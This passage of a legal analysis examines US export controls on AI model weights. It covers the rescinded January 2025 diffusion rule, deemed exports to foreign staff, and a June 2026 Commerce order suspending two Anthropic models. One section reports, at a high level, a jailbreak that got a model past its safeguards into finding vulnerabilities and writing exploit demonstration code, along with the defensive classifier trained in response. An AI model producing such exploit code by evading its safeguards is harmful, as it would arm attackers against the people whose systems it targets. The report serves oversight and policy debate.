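The rule required a licence to export, reexport or transfer covered weights to anyone in any country. BIS gave regional stability as the main reason for control. It grouped recipients by where they, or their ultimate parent companies, had their headquarters. The favoured group was the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

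BIS would apply a presumption of denial to recipients headquartered anywhere else. The preamble is inconsistent, because one passage applies that presumption to every application for weights, while another provides for a presumption of approval for the favoured group. The regulation contains only the presumption of denial for recipients from outside the group.

Most recipients from the allied countries listed in the rule could use a new exception, License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), to receive weights without applying for a license. They could hold the weights in any country except Macau and those in Country Group D:5. A French company could therefore keep covered weights in Brazil, while a Brazilian company would face a presumption of denial even if it kept them in France.

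The rule did not restrict access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer send questions and receive answers while the weights stay with the developer. The Brazilian company could still buy this kind of access.

The rule covered deemed exports, but the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted the "permanent regular employees" of companies in the favoured group. A foreign engineer with a permanent job at an American laboratory could therefore work with the weights without a licence. A foreign contractor or visiting researcher would not have qualified under the regulation's wording, although the preamble refers more loosely to persons such companies employ.

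### The security conditions

To use License Exception AIA, an exporter had to ensure the recipient would store the weights in a facility meeting three sets of security rules, which BIS took from its programme for approved data centres.

The first set of requirements covered the building and its systems. The data centre had to meet standards based on FedRAMP High, the US government's programme for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year, and the operator had to make the certificate available to BIS. The main server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

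The second covered the weights themselves, which had to be stored on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data. The operator also had to limit how fast information could leave through any connection to the weights. If the permitted rate would let someone extract all the weights within six months, the connection could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed API.

At two bytes per parameter, the 400-billion-parameter model's weights take up 800 gigabytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the limit is about 51 kilobytes a second. That is slower than most home internet connections, and any service with many users would exceed it. In practice, nearly every commercial use of the model would have to go through a reviewed API.

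The third covered people. Operators had to vet anyone with unescorted access and exclude those who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in Macau or a D:5 country. Former employees of private companies from those places needed further checks. Operators also had to run a programme to detect insider threats.

These conditions addressed theft more directly than the licence requirement did, because that requirement only restrained people who complied with it. But BIS imposed the conditions through an export exception, so an American developer that kept its only copy of the weights in Texas did not have to meet them, even though that copy was just as attractive to thieves.

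### Models trained abroad

BIS extended the control to some foreign models through a foreign direct product rule. Such rules apply the EAR to foreign-made items because of the American technology involved in making them. Section 734.9(l) applied the EAR to covered weights produced by a "complete plant" or a "major component" of a plant outside the United States, if that plant or component was itself an advanced chip, server or similar product subject to the EAR.

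BIS treated a data centre as a factory and the weights as its product. If a French company trained a covered model in Paris on servers containing Nvidia chips, the weights would be subject to the EAR even if no American had worked on the model. The company would need a US licence to send them to a Brazilian customer. Fine-tuning or compressing the model on other chips afterwards would not remove that requirement.

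The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that foreign weights posed the same risks as American ones and that nobody could train models at this scale without advanced chips, many of which were direct products of US technology. The argument is stronger for chips than for weights. Earlier foreign direct product rules mostly covered physical goods made with US designs or tools, whereas this one covered what a chip's owner computed with it. The same logic would let BIS claim control over any valuable file produced on an American-designed processor, although BIS applied it only to the weights in 4E091.

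### Red Flag 28

In BIS's guidance to exporters, a red flag is a warning sign that a customer may be planning something the EAR prohibit. Ignoring one can count as evidence of knowledge. Red Flag 28 applied when a company that rents out computing power was helping to train a covered model for a customer that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the favoured group.

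The preamble describes a foreign company that sets up an American subsidiary, which rents chips in the United States from an American cloud provider to train a model. When training finishes, the provider gives the subsidiary the weights. This transfer is not an export, because the subsidiary is an American company. But the subsidiary can quickly send the weights to its parent, and if it does so without a licence, the provider may have aided the violation.

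BIS said the provider should ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider should apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needed one. The provider did not have to refuse the work, or report the training run or the customer's answer to BIS.

Red Flag 28 shows how far BIS thought its authority over items extended into domestic transactions. BIS relied on the risk of a later export, and the main sanction was liability for helping with a violation. The same reasoning would not support questions about an American company training a model for its own use unless there was some sign that the weights would leave the country.

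### What BIS would have learned

The January 2025 rule would have given officials little information about the models they most wanted to know about. The table gives some examples, using Brazil to represent any country outside both the favoured group and Country Group D:5.

| Event | Position under the rule | What BIS would have received |
|---|---|---|
| An American company trains a covered model in Texas and keeps it there | No licence needed | Nothing |
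| The company copies the weights to its own data centre in Brazil | License Exception AIA, if the site is secure | No report; the site's security certificate on request |
| The company sends the weights to a Brazilian customer | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial | An application naming the recipient and the intended use |
| A Brazilian company's American subsidiary trains a covered model on a US cloud | Red Flag 28; licence needed if the weights leave | Nothing, unless someone applies |
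| An approved data-centre operator wants to train a covered model in Brazil | BIS must authorize the training | A request before training begins |

The second row matters most for a register of recipients. American developers could copy their weights to their own sites in most of the world without telling the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). For chips, the same exception required the exporter to get a signed certificate from the buyer and send it to BIS before the first shipment if the buyer was receiving a large enough quantity. BIS could have extended that requirement to weights by adding a few words, and a report from an exporter using a licence exception is among the easiest kinds to defend under the Act. If BIS brought back the control, extending the requirement to weights would be the simplest way to build a register, though it would cover only copies that went abroad.

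Licence applications would not have filled the gap. BIS expected the whole rule to add about 800 submissions, and most of the rule concerned chips. Companies would also have had little reason to apply for a licence that BIS had said it would probably refuse.

In the last row, BIS would have received advance notice of a training run through the validated end user programme. An operator that joined had to agree, among other conditions, that without BIS's permission neither it nor its parent or subsidiaries would train a covered model outside the favoured countries, or rent out computing power to train one for a company from outside those countries.

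The rental condition contains no exception for computers in the United States, so an American cloud company that had joined the programme would apparently have needed permission to train a covered model in Texas for a Brazilian customer. Red Flag 28 alone would only have required the company to ask the customer a question. BIS could impose the stricter requirement because the company had accepted it in exchange for easier chip exports to its foreign data centres.

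Operators approved for a single country also had to give BIS a list of their current customers twice a year, and all approved operators had to report their chips. BIS could have combined these reports to see who might be training large models abroad, but neither included the size of a training run or the location of the weights.

BIS could have extended the bargain to require reports on domestic training, at least from companies that wanted to build large data centres overseas. A developer with no such plans could have stayed out of the programme.

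### The rule's two endings

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025. They had until 15 January 2026 to meet the three sets of security rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that licence exceptions and authorizations were available sooner for companies that could move quickly.

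On 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce it in the meantime. BIS issued several guidance documents the same week. The section on US persons covers one of them, a policy statement on AI training.

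The Commerce Department said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. BIS also objected that the rule had damaged relations with countries it relegated to "second-tier" status (Swanson 2025, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*). Nvidia and AMD had argued that limits on chips would push foreign buyers towards China, and the European Commission wanted all EU members to have unrestricted access. Some AI companies had supported the rule, according to Mondaq.

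Most of these complaints concerned chips and the ranking of countries. The control on weights was rescinded along with the rest of the rule, and the reported reasons include no specific objection to that control.

An instruction not to enforce a regulation does not repeal it, so entry 4E091 stayed in the EAR for another year and a half, including in June 2026, when the government issued an order on two Anthropic models (described in a later section). *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), formally rescinds the regulations that carried out the January 2025 rule, which BIS says it never enforced. The new rule is mainly about foreign companies' use of chips in rented data centres. BIS released it in mid-November, with publication and legal effect due on 19 November 2026, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access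 to Advanced Computing* (2026) also reported.

BIS did not say at either stage that it lacked the power to control weights. In 2025 it cited cost, innovation and diplomacy, and in 2026 it presented the repeal as a formality completing the earlier decision. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises doubts about the Act's reach, but they concern the new restrictions on remote computing. A future administration could therefore restore something like 4E091 without having to explain away an earlier admission that BIS lacked authority.

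The rule's history provides little support for BIS's authority over model weights. BIS asserted that authority once, in January 2025, and never used it against anyone. The parts of the rule that seem most open to challenge, such as treating a data centre as a factory for weights, remain untested.

### Controls that still apply

Closed model weights in the United States remain subject to the EAR after the repeal because they are still software or technology that their owner has not published. Without 4E091, the weights of a general-purpose model would ordinarily fall into the residual class, EAR99. The weights of a specialized model could still come under another entry, such as one covering software or technology for a listed weapon.

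A company can send EAR99 weights to most countries without a licence, but it needs one for most exports to heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea. The rules on end users, end uses and "is informed" notices still apply.

The special rule for models trained abroad no longer applies either. A French company's weights are no longer subject to the EAR merely because the company trained them on controlled chips, although the chips are still controlled.

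The difference between 4E091 and EAR99 matters less for reporting than it might seem, because even under 4E091 an American developer could have sent weights to its own foreign sites without telling BIS. BIS mainly loses the licence applications it would have received from companies that wanted to supply customers outside the favoured group. A developer that now sends closed weights to a Brazilian customer generally only has to keep a record of the export.

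## Deemed exports: access by foreign nationals inside the United States

The deemed-export rule is the only part of the Act's power over items that clearly applies inside the United States. Under this rule, a developer's giving controlled weights to a foreign employee in San Francisco can count as an export.

### Release to a foreign person

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restates the deemed export rule in 15 CFR 734.13(a)(2), which covers technology and source code "but not object code" (software in machine-readable form). BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* also states that a transfer of technology or software between two people in the United States is not an export if the recipient is not a foreign person. Whether an engineer exports model weights by giving them to a colleague in the United States therefore depends on whether the colleague is a foreign person.

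Section 734.15 describes two forms of release. A foreign person may inspect an item, visually or otherwise, in a way that reveals technology or source code, or someone may exchange technology or source code with a foreign person, orally or in writing. A conversation at a whiteboard can therefore be a release, but walking past a locked server is not, because it reveals no controlled technology or code. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from the national accelerator laboratory at Stanford, also lists hands-on training as a form of release when it involves technology for using controlled equipment.

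BIS has narrowed or widened the definition of an export for particular products. A transfer of encryption software inside the United States counts as an export only if it goes to a foreign country's embassy or affiliate. For some spacecraft, giving a foreign national ownership or control is an export even if the spacecraft doesn't move. BIS could presumably write a special definition for weights too, as long as it stayed within the Act.

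### Who is foreign, and from where

A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual", a term from immigration law that includes refugees and people with asylum. An engineer on a temporary work visa is a foreign person no matter how long she has lived in the United States. The deemed export rule stops applying to her once she becomes a permanent resident.

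Under section 734.13(b), a release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The older text, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), referred to the foreign national's "home country or countries", which left it unclear how to treat someone with two passports. The current test is easy to apply from documents, but it is a weak measure of a person's actual ties.

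### Research meant for publication

Section 734.8 excludes technology and software that arise from fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. Research at companies can qualify as well as research at universities. Research still qualifies if the researchers briefly delay publication to protect a patent, or if a sponsor checks that the paper leaves out the sponsor's confidential information.

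Closed weights do not qualify, because the developer has decided not to publish them. The unfinished weights of an open model being trained by a university group do qualify, so the group's foreign students can work on them. If the group finds that the finished model is good at designing pathogens and decides not to release it, the weights become subject to the EAR. Giving them to another foreign student could then require a licence if BIS controls weights of that kind. The group would have avoided this burden by publishing the weights.

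The exclusion covers the results of research but not its inputs, so a company that lends its closed weights to a university for an experiment can't rely on it, even if the university will publish the results.

### Four kinds of access to weights

If BIS again controlled weights as technology, as it did in January 2025, whether an employee needed a licence would depend on what she could do with the model.

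A foreign national copying the weights file is the clearest case of a deemed export, because entry 4E091 defined the controlled technology as the parameters themselves, and a copy contains all of them. BIS evidently agreed, since it exempted some employees who would otherwise have needed licences.

It is harder to decide whether holding credentials that allow copying counts as a release. Section 734.15(b) requires authorization for "any act causing the release" of technology, including through passwords or decryption keys. Under section 734.19, a company also needs authorization to hand over such a key if it knows that an unauthorized release will result. A laboratory therefore needs a licence to give a foreign engineer a key for a job that involves opening the weights. If she holds the key only for emergencies and never uses it, there has probably been no release.

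Section 734.18(c) provides that the ability to access properly encrypted technology is not a release. A cautious lawyer might infer that the ability to access unencrypted technology sometimes is. That inference seems weak, because BIS may have included the provision only to reassure cloud companies, but a laboratory might still apply for licenses for all foreign nationals with credentials. Encryption is only a partial solution, because a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever administers the server may be able to read them.

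The deemed export rule expressly covers source code, so it applies to reading training code. But a licence requirement would depend on the code's own classification, and 4E091 covered only parameters. Code for training a general-purpose model would usually be EAR99, and much of it is public. Foreign staff could therefore have kept reading it while the weights were controlled.

A foreign national who only sends prompts sees the model's answers but not its weights, so on the ordinary reading the laboratory has not released the weights to her. Under a broader view, in a National Law Review note on the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, a foreign employee's use of a restricted model can itself be a deemed export. The next section examines that dispute. Separately, if the model gives the user controlled chip-design files, that is a release of the design technology, just as if a colleague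 had emailed them.

Many researchers' work falls between these cases. For example, a researcher may fine-tune a model through an internal tool that never displays or copies the weights. She changes the weights but never sees them, so the text does not seem to cover her.

### A laboratory with 1,000 technical staff

A hypothetical laboratory has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 300 are foreign nationals without permanent residence or protected status. Forty of the 1,000 can copy the weights and do so for their work. If foreign nationals make up the same share of those 40 as of the whole staff, 12 of them are foreign persons (0.3 × 40). If a third of the foreign nationals in each group come from D:5 countries such as China, that is 100 people in the laboratory, including 4 of the 12 who can copy the weights.

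| Status of the weights | Staff needing a licence if only copying counts | If sending prompts also counts |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled worldwide | 12 | 300 |
| Controlled only for D:5 nationals | 4 | 100 |
| Uncontrolled (EAR99) | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column assumes that everyone uses the model. The last row excludes nationals of the most heavily sanctioned countries and people under individual restrictions, whom the laboratory would have to check separately.

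A worldwide control can still affect very few people. If 12 foreign nationals had access to model weights while the January 2025 exemption was in force, 10 as permanent employees and 2 as contractors, only the contractors' access would have required licences.

The outcome of the dispute over prompts could multiply the number of licences by 25, whereas extending the control from D:5 nationals to all foreign nationals would only triple it. The laboratory can also reduce the number by letting fewer people copy the weights. If it cut that group from 40 to 10, it would expect to need about 3 licences under a worldwide control, and fewer people could steal the weights.

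### How long a licence takes

The licensing figures in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* do not separate deemed exports from shipments or show employees' nationalities. The 62-day average is therefore only a rough guide to how long an employer would wait.

Two years earlier the process was faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* says that BIS processed 37,943 applications in an average of 38 days. It approved 85%, denied 2% and returned the rest without action. Applications involving China averaged about 77 days in fiscal year 2022, compared with about 40 for all applications, and the government approved about 70% of those involving China, according to David Shepardson of Reuters. These figures also combine licences for foreign nationals with licences for shipments, but a laboratory that wanted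 a licence for a Chinese engineer would be unwise to plan on the general average.

BIS describes its 2025 performance as expeditious because 62 days is well within the 90-day statutory benchmark. A July letter to the agency, posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites reports of routine applications held indefinitely despite that benchmark, and says the Commerce Department has lost roughly 20% of its staff. Twelve more applications would make no difference to BIS, but each one could keep a new engineer at the laboratory from accessing the weights for two months or more.

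BIS has sometimes spared employers this wait. When it restricted advanced chips in October 2022, it excluded certain deemed exports. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, companies could release the related technology and source code to Chinese nationals in the United States without a licence. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023) warned that the exclusion could pose a significant risk of technology reaching China's military. BIS largely gave up its power over foreign staff in two major AI controls, this one and the January 2025 rule, which exempted employees.

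### A register of foreign staff

BIS could use the deemed-export rule to require each laboratory to list the foreign persons with access to its controlled weights. The general licences for transistor and quantum technology, which require annual reports and notices of departure, are a close precedent.

The immigration service already collects a small part of this information. An employer that sponsors a worker for certain visas, including the H-1B visa for skilled jobs, must certify on Form I-129 whether the worker will need a deemed-export licence. The form does not provide an ongoing record of who can open which files.

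A register would depend on BIS controlling the weights first. The Act defines an export "with respect to an item subject to controls", and a laboratory whose weights are EAR99 can generally share them with its foreign staff without permission. In that case, BIS would have no licence or exception to attach a reporting condition to. It could still invoke section 4813(a)(8), the general power to require necessary information, but it would have to explain why it needed the names of people whose access it had chosen not to restrict.

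The control could be very light, though. In 2024 BIS introduced the transistor and quantum controls and their general licences in a single rule. It could do the same for weights, with a general licence that gave all foreign staff access without waiting for approval, provided the laboratory reported them.

Such a register could also reveal some training runs. During a run, engineers save and open intermediate copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Under a threshold like the one in 4E091, a checkpoint would be controlled once the run passed 10²⁶ operations, and the next foreign engineer to open one would receive a deemed export. If BIS required a report within, say, 30 days of the first release, it would learn that a covered model existed, perhaps before training had finished, even if the weights never left the country.

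This is the closest the power over items comes to a duty to report domestic training, and a laboratory could avoid it by keeping foreign staff away from the weights. BIS would also have an incomplete list for security purposes, since in the example it would learn the names of 12 people but not those of the other 28 who could leak the same file.

### Hiring and discrimination

Some laboratories will give jobs to Americans if doing so avoids licences and reports, but federal law restricts this practice. Section 1324b of title 8 of the U.S. Code generally forbids employers to prefer citizens over other protected individuals, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin.

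For permanent residents and refugees, the conflict mostly results from misunderstanding. The deemed-export rule exempts them, so it gives employers no reason to turn them away. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had rejected refugees and people with asylum while falsely claiming that export law required it to. The department dropped the case in 2025.

Workers on temporary visas have a stronger complaint. Section 1324b does not protect them from an employer that prefers citizens, and a control limited to D:5 nationals would make a laboratory treat a Chinese engineer differently from a French engineer with the same visa. The government can answer that the test is citizenship or residence, not ancestry, and that the law requires employers to get a licence, not to refuse to hire. That answer would probably succeed in court, but it would not help the Chinese engineer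 much. A manager choosing between two equal candidates has an obvious reason to pick the one who can start without waiting for a licence, and few applicants could prove why they were rejected.

A register that didn't require individual licences would reduce this problem, since adding a name to a report takes minutes. A worldwide control would avoid singling out a few nationalities but would burden more people.

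Nationality is also a crude measure of risk, and BIS accepts this when the employer is abroad. Section 734.20 states that nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access". A foreign company that may lawfully hold controlled technology can often share it with a permanent employee from a third country after screening her for "substantive contacts" with D:5 countries, such as regular travel to them or a home or salary there. The company must keep the screening records for at least five years and show them to BIS on request. A British laboratory authorized to hold the weights could therefore itself clear a Chinese engineer for whom an American laboratory might need a licence.

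BIS could offer American employers the same option through a licence exception. The screening would be fairer than a rule based on passports alone, but employers would have to question staff, mostly those from a few countries, about their travel and finances.

Foreign staff might also worry about what the government would do with their names. The Act restricts public release of reported information, but this does not obviously stop BIS from sharing a register of names with immigration officials. BIS could instead ask only for the number, nationalities and roles of foreign staff with access, and leave their names in the laboratory's records unless an investigation required them.

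## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, to get a licence before exporting its two newest models or releasing them to any foreign national. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later.

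Nearly all of those users used the models over the internet and never had a copy of the weights. The order could restrict their access only if using a model on someone else's computers counts as receiving an export, which BIS did not claim in its January 2025 rule.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and received its approval, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

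The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Commerce did not publish it, but Reuters and Bloomberg obtained copies. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). He expressly included deemed exports, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

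Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to act, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). That night, the company announced the shutdown and apologized to customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restriction on Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which removed the licence requirement for organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that over 100 organizations were approved, all American companies or federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline until Anthropic restored it on 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew the whole order.

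### The jailbreak report

Commerce acted after researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's position through David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, who said the jailbreak amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and exposed nothing unique to Mythos. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model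 it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration.

Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting the restrictions on its models lifted. But more than 80 outside cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the administration to lift them.

During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

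That last claim, if accurate, is awkward for the government. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce. If CAISI thought the original safeguards were so strong, it is hard to see why Commerce found the risk unacceptable, unless officials were relying on something else.

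Officials may have had another reason for the order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions reporting that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The claim came from a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with it. Some observers suspected the order was retaliation, because the administration had already blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

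### The two powers Lutnick cited

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, an end-use control that BIS can apply through an "is informed" notice. The other is section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

Under section 744.22(b), BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence to export any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. This power suits a fast, private order to one company. It also covers EAR99 items, so BIS did not have to add the models to the control list first.

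The text fits a worldwide order much less well. Lutnick used a provision about Chinese and Russian military intelligence to restrict a Japanese student and a British bank. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable. Commerce could answer that accounts are easy to share and that a Chinese officer could sign up through a front company in London, but the order would not have stopped him from signing up through one in Delaware.

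BIS more often uses these notices for narrower transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* gives the example of chip exports to particular customers who may be involved in weapons work. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for concern but calls a worldwide requirement on this ground "without precedent".

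An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never before used the interim power in section 4817. The section allows Commerce to act by letter, but only for technologies that the interagency process has identified as emerging or foundational. There is no public sign that officials had identified either model, or frontier models in general. AI had been a candidate for identification since 2018, but candidate status doesn't meet the section's requirement.

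Kessler told the House committee that the order did not go through interagency review and did not need to, because BIS can send "is informed" letters without the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy Departments. That is a reasonable defence of a notice under section 744.22(b), but it does not answer the objection under section 4817, because a technology comes under that section's power only through the interagency process.

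Even if both grounds were sound, Commerce still needed an export, reexport or in-country transfer of an item, because each ground restricts only those activities.

### The model as an item

Rozenshtein argues that the weights are the easiest part of a model to control, and closed weights are already subject to the EAR. Lutnick instead named the "Claude Mythos 5 Model" and the "Claude Fable 5 Model". Mayer Brown says this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The firm objects that the definition of technology requires an item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use, and that Lutnick did not identify one.

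This looks like a drafting problem. Commerce could have named the weights and said that they are necessary to run the model. It did not rely on entry 4E091, which BIS had promised not to enforce. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use the 0Y521 series, a holding category for items that do not yet have their own entry, to publish a common threshold for all developers.

Better drafting would not have helped Commerce control access by Anthropic's customers, because customers do not receive the weights when they send a prompt. A control on weights would mainly have affected foreign engineers at Anthropic who could copy or open the weights. Rozenshtein notes that this might have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

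The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that Anthropic could have escaped the order because the EAR exclude published software. That argument seems weak because publication under the EAR means making the software itself available. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5, but buyers got no software or weights that they could pass on.

### Whether an answer is an export

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the weights, dangerous answers, and any use of the running model. The table applies each possibility to invented cases, assuming a worldwide licence requirement.

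| Event | Control on weights | Control on dangerous answers | Control on all access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A French engineer at Anthropic copies the weights in San Francisco | Licence needed | No licence | Licence needed |
| A Canadian in Toronto asks for a cake recipe | No licence | No licence | Licence needed |
| The same Canadian receives attack code that counts as controlled technology | No licence | Licence needed | Licence needed |
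| An American citizen visiting Paris asks for a cake recipe | No licence | No licence | Licence needed |
| An American citizen in Texas receives the attack code | No licence | No licence | No licence |

The American in Paris needs a licence in the last column because the order covered foreign destinations as well as foreign people. The bottom row shows that export law is poorly suited to dealing with jailbreaks. If a safeguard fails, it fails for Americans too, and none of these controls would have kept the attack code from an American criminal in the United States.

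Commerce evidently meant to control all access. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that there were safeguards "to permit certain trusted partners to access" Mythos 5 (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He then removed the licence requirement for exports to those partners. They were getting a hosted service, so he must have thought that providing it would otherwise require a licence.

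The case against this reading is that no item seems to leave the country. When a user in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay where they are, and the user sees neither the source code nor the model's architecture. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access, and BIS's older advice on cloud computing, discussed in a later section, suggests the same.

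For foreign users inside the United States, Commerce would need to show a release. The *Harvard Law Review* essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that theoretical or potential access is not one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* takes the broader view that a foreign employee's use of a restricted model can be a deemed export. The firm was advising clients on how to avoid violations while the order was in force, and it did not try to show that the regulations support that view.

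BIS's actions in January 2025 are probably the best evidence that answering a query through an API does not export the model. BIS thought the most advanced weights dangerous enough to require a licence for every foreign destination, yet it did not restrict ordinary API access. If it had considered each answer an export of the model, it would have had to explain why it was allowing billions of exports.

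According to the essay, Commerce will probably reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model through distillation, in which a developer sends the model a huge number of questions and uses the replies to train another model. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies such as DeepSeek of doing this. On this argument, if enough questions can extract a model's abilities, allowing unlimited questions is much like handing over the model.

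The essay compares this with object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison helps only with users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export of software. A better argument is that distillation creates new weights. These may reproduce some of the original model's abilities, but the foreign laboratory trains them itself and never receives the originals. BIS addressed distillation in January 2025 by changing how developers counted training operations, and did not treat the model's answers as exports.

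In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both see this as a sign that BIS did not already have that power. This is only modest evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt, and the Senate had not acted on this one when Commerce sent its letter.

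### Answers as controlled technology

Commerce has a better argument about what the model writes. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user detailed instructions for building a controlled cyberattack tool, those instructions might themselves be technology under the EAR, and the user would certainly have received them. The EAR's definition of technology doesn't require a human author, and Rozenshtein thinks it arguably covers such answers.

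This theory would cover only a small share of answers. Commerce would have to name the controlled item that the information helps someone develop or use, and it did not do so in the letter. Much of a model's output about software flaws is also in public databases and papers, and published information is outside the EAR. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were already known. If they were also public, Commerce would have a stronger case for controlling the exploit code than the list of flaws.

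To justify a ban on all foreign access by the danger of some answers, Commerce has to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers. Rozenshtein calls this a prophylactic justification and notes that it depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. The 2016 rule is also an obstacle, because an answer that nobody has asked for yet is only potential access to technology.

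The better reading of the current text is that a person who uses a hosted model and gets ordinary answers has not received an export. An answer that contains controlled technology is an export of that technology when it goes to a foreign person, whether a person or a model wrote it. Lawyers who have studied the order disagree about how weak its legal basis was. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, called the legal framework facially plausible, while the later *Harvard Law Review* essay called the order's backing "novel and uncertain". The text of the letter mostly supports the essay's view.

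None of this made it safe for Anthropic to keep the models running. It could have argued that hosted access was not an export and that the letter therefore did not apply to its customers, but it had 90 minutes to decide whether to rely on that reading under threat of prosecution. The shutdown is therefore weak evidence of who was right on the law.

### Congress and the courts

Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the factual basis for the military-intelligence finding and whether Commerce had completed the process in section 4817. They also asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether other developers had received or would receive similar letters.

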